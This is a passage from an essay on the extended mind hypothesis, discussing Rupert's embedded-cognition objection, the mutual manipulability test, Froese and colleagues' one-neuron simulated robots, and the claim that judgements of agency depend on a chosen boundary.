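Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that the constitution claim does not follow from the explanation claim, because understanding one thing often requires knowing about another that is not part of it. For example, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

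Rupert's alternative is embedded cognition, the view that thinking happens inside the organism but depends on its surroundings far more than people expected. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He could keep a detailed picture of the room in his head and search it for a match with his memory of her face, but it is much easier to remember that she is the only one there and look for something moving. Because he relied on the room, psychologists who want to understand how he found her need to study it, but that gives them no reason to treat it as part of his mind.

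Rupert argues that if embedded cognition explains the evidence as well as extended cognition does, we should prefer embedded cognition because it changes less of what we already accept. This is a sensible tie-breaker, and it works well for reactive mechanisms. Agre and Horswill could describe the cook and the kitchen separately and still explain how the program Toast cooked breakfast.

Rupert also objects that Otto would have too many beliefs under the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Anyone with a telephone can call directory assistance, which is always available, easy to use, and generally trusted. By those conditions, Otto would have a belief about the telephone number of every stranger in the directory. The fourth condition excludes these beliefs because it requires that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past. But this makes a conscious act inside Otto's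 head essential, which fits embedded cognition better than the claim that location doesn't matter. Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would usually fail their conditions too, but they wrote before smartphones made it constantly available.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for what counts as a component of a mechanism. Something is a component if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes it. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, applies the test to minds, where experiments could then replace arguments about what cognition is.

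Otto's notebook seems to pass this test. If somebody changes the address in it, Otto remembers the wrong street, and if somebody prompts him to recall the address, he opens the notebook. The museum fails because prompting Otto to recall its location has no effect on the building. Gillett and colleagues (2022) explain that researchers need a test like this to avoid "cognitive bloat", in which the mind is taken to include everything that influences it.

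But suppose the room is dark and Otto switches on a lamp to read his notebook. Without a working bulb he cannot remember the address, and getting him to remember it makes the lamp light up. The lamp passes both halves of the test, yet few people would call it part of his memory. The test also requires us to decide beforehand what the whole process includes. The notebook is a component if "remembering" includes looking things up, but only an input if it means just what Otto's brain does. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, examines Kaplan's version and also finds that the test alone cannot settle whether cognition is extended.

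*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the test by linking it to dynamical systems. It argues that when two things continuously affect each other, their causal relation can be a form of constitution. Froese and colleagues had a similar aim when they built their pair of agents that interact through sound.

### Two agents with one neuron each

The two agents are simulated robots, each with a disc-shaped body, two motors and two sound sensors. Each constantly makes a sound that the other can hear. An evolutionary search rewarded the robots for quickly getting close and staying close. The researchers began with three neurons in each robot, removed two, and found to their surprise that the robots could still find each other with one neuron each. They spiralled towards each other and collided repeatedly.

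On its own, each robot's neuron soon settles at a constant value, but while the robots were interacting, its activity rose and fell without exactly repeating. Froese and colleagues found this pattern to be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow over time. A smoothly changing system needs at least three variables to be chaotic, and the neuron supplies only one. The other variables must come from the robots' bodies, their positions and the other robot. When the researchers let the robots pass through each other instead of colliding, the robots came to rest in the same place and their neurons settled.

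To avoid cognitive bloat, Froese and colleagues count a process as part of a system only if it both enables and depends on some other process in that system. A signal from an independent timer could also make a small network chaotic, but it would not count because the network has no effect on the timer. The sound that reaches each robot counts because it depends partly on how that robot has moved. They conclude that the interaction partly constitutes the neuron's complex activity rather than just causing it.

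The model supports the explanation claim well, but the same reasoning about constitution would apply to foxes and rabbits. In simple models, the two populations affect each other and their numbers rise and fall together, though neither would fluctuate this way alone. Both are part of one ecosystem, but the rabbits are not part of the foxes. Likewise, the two robots and their surroundings form a larger system, but we need a further argument to show that this system is a mind, or that one robot belongs to the other's mind.

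Froese and colleagues quote a claim by Chemero that inferring constitution from coupling is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear, meaning that each thing's effect on the other is in simple proportion. But linear coupling can also produce new behaviour. Beer's scheme of two coupled equations allows a linear pair in which both quantities oscillate, though neither could do so alone. If linear coupling does not make one thing part of another, then behaviour that is impossible in isolation is not enough to establish constitution.

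Froese and colleagues acknowledge that they found one solution without searching systematically for others, and that some brain activity arises mainly within the brain.

### Who draws the boundary

All these arguments assume that we know where the agent ends. Suppose that Otto reaches the museum on 90% of his attempts with his notebook and 10% without it. Where we draw the agent's boundary doesn't change his behaviour, but it changes how we explain the difference. If we draw the boundary at his skin, the same agent does well in an environment with a notebook and badly in one without, so we attribute the difference to the environment. If we include the notebook, we have two different agents in the same city, so we attribute the difference entirely to the agent.

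In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. To have agency, the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it senses. They argue that we can apply each of these four conditions only after making a choice, so every judgement about agency depends on a set of four choices, which they call a reference frame.

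As an example of the choice of boundary, the physicist Niels Bohr described a person exploring with a stick, who might treat it as part of the body or as another object in the room, depending on the activity. Similarly, when a neural network learns from reward, programmers can treat the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers as part of the environment. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that this choice can change which policy is best for the agent.

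The other conditions are no easier to define. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our description.

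Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically but have not yet proved it formally. They also leave open how to choose a frame and whether their conclusion extends from agency to intelligence. It seems to extend at least to beliefs, because in Virgo and colleagues' theorem an observer also has to decide what counts as the agent.

Some of the boundaries they call arbitrary are more useful than others. Someone who wants to know how a robot will do in another building should include whatever the robot will take with it. By that rule, Otto's notebook is inside the boundary and the street signs are outside, which may be why the notebook is a more convincing example of an extended mind than the signs. A doctor who wants to know how Otto's disease is progressing should leave the notebook out.

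Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that drawing any boundary in advance leaves out the process by which agents, and the boundaries between them and their surroundings, come to exist. They regard this process as a form of intelligence too, and object that Legg and Hutter's definition ignores it by starting with a finished agent, a separate environment and a given goal. The objection is fair, but without some boundary we cannot say which agent succeeded or compare it with another.

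The choice of boundary also creates a problem for the attribution claim. If we treat the ant and the beach as a single agent and credit it with the ant's return, this larger agent still has its own environment, which we must describe to explain its success. If we give the beach part of the credit because the ant could not have got home without it, we must also give part to the tide, because the ant could not have got home if the tide had come in.
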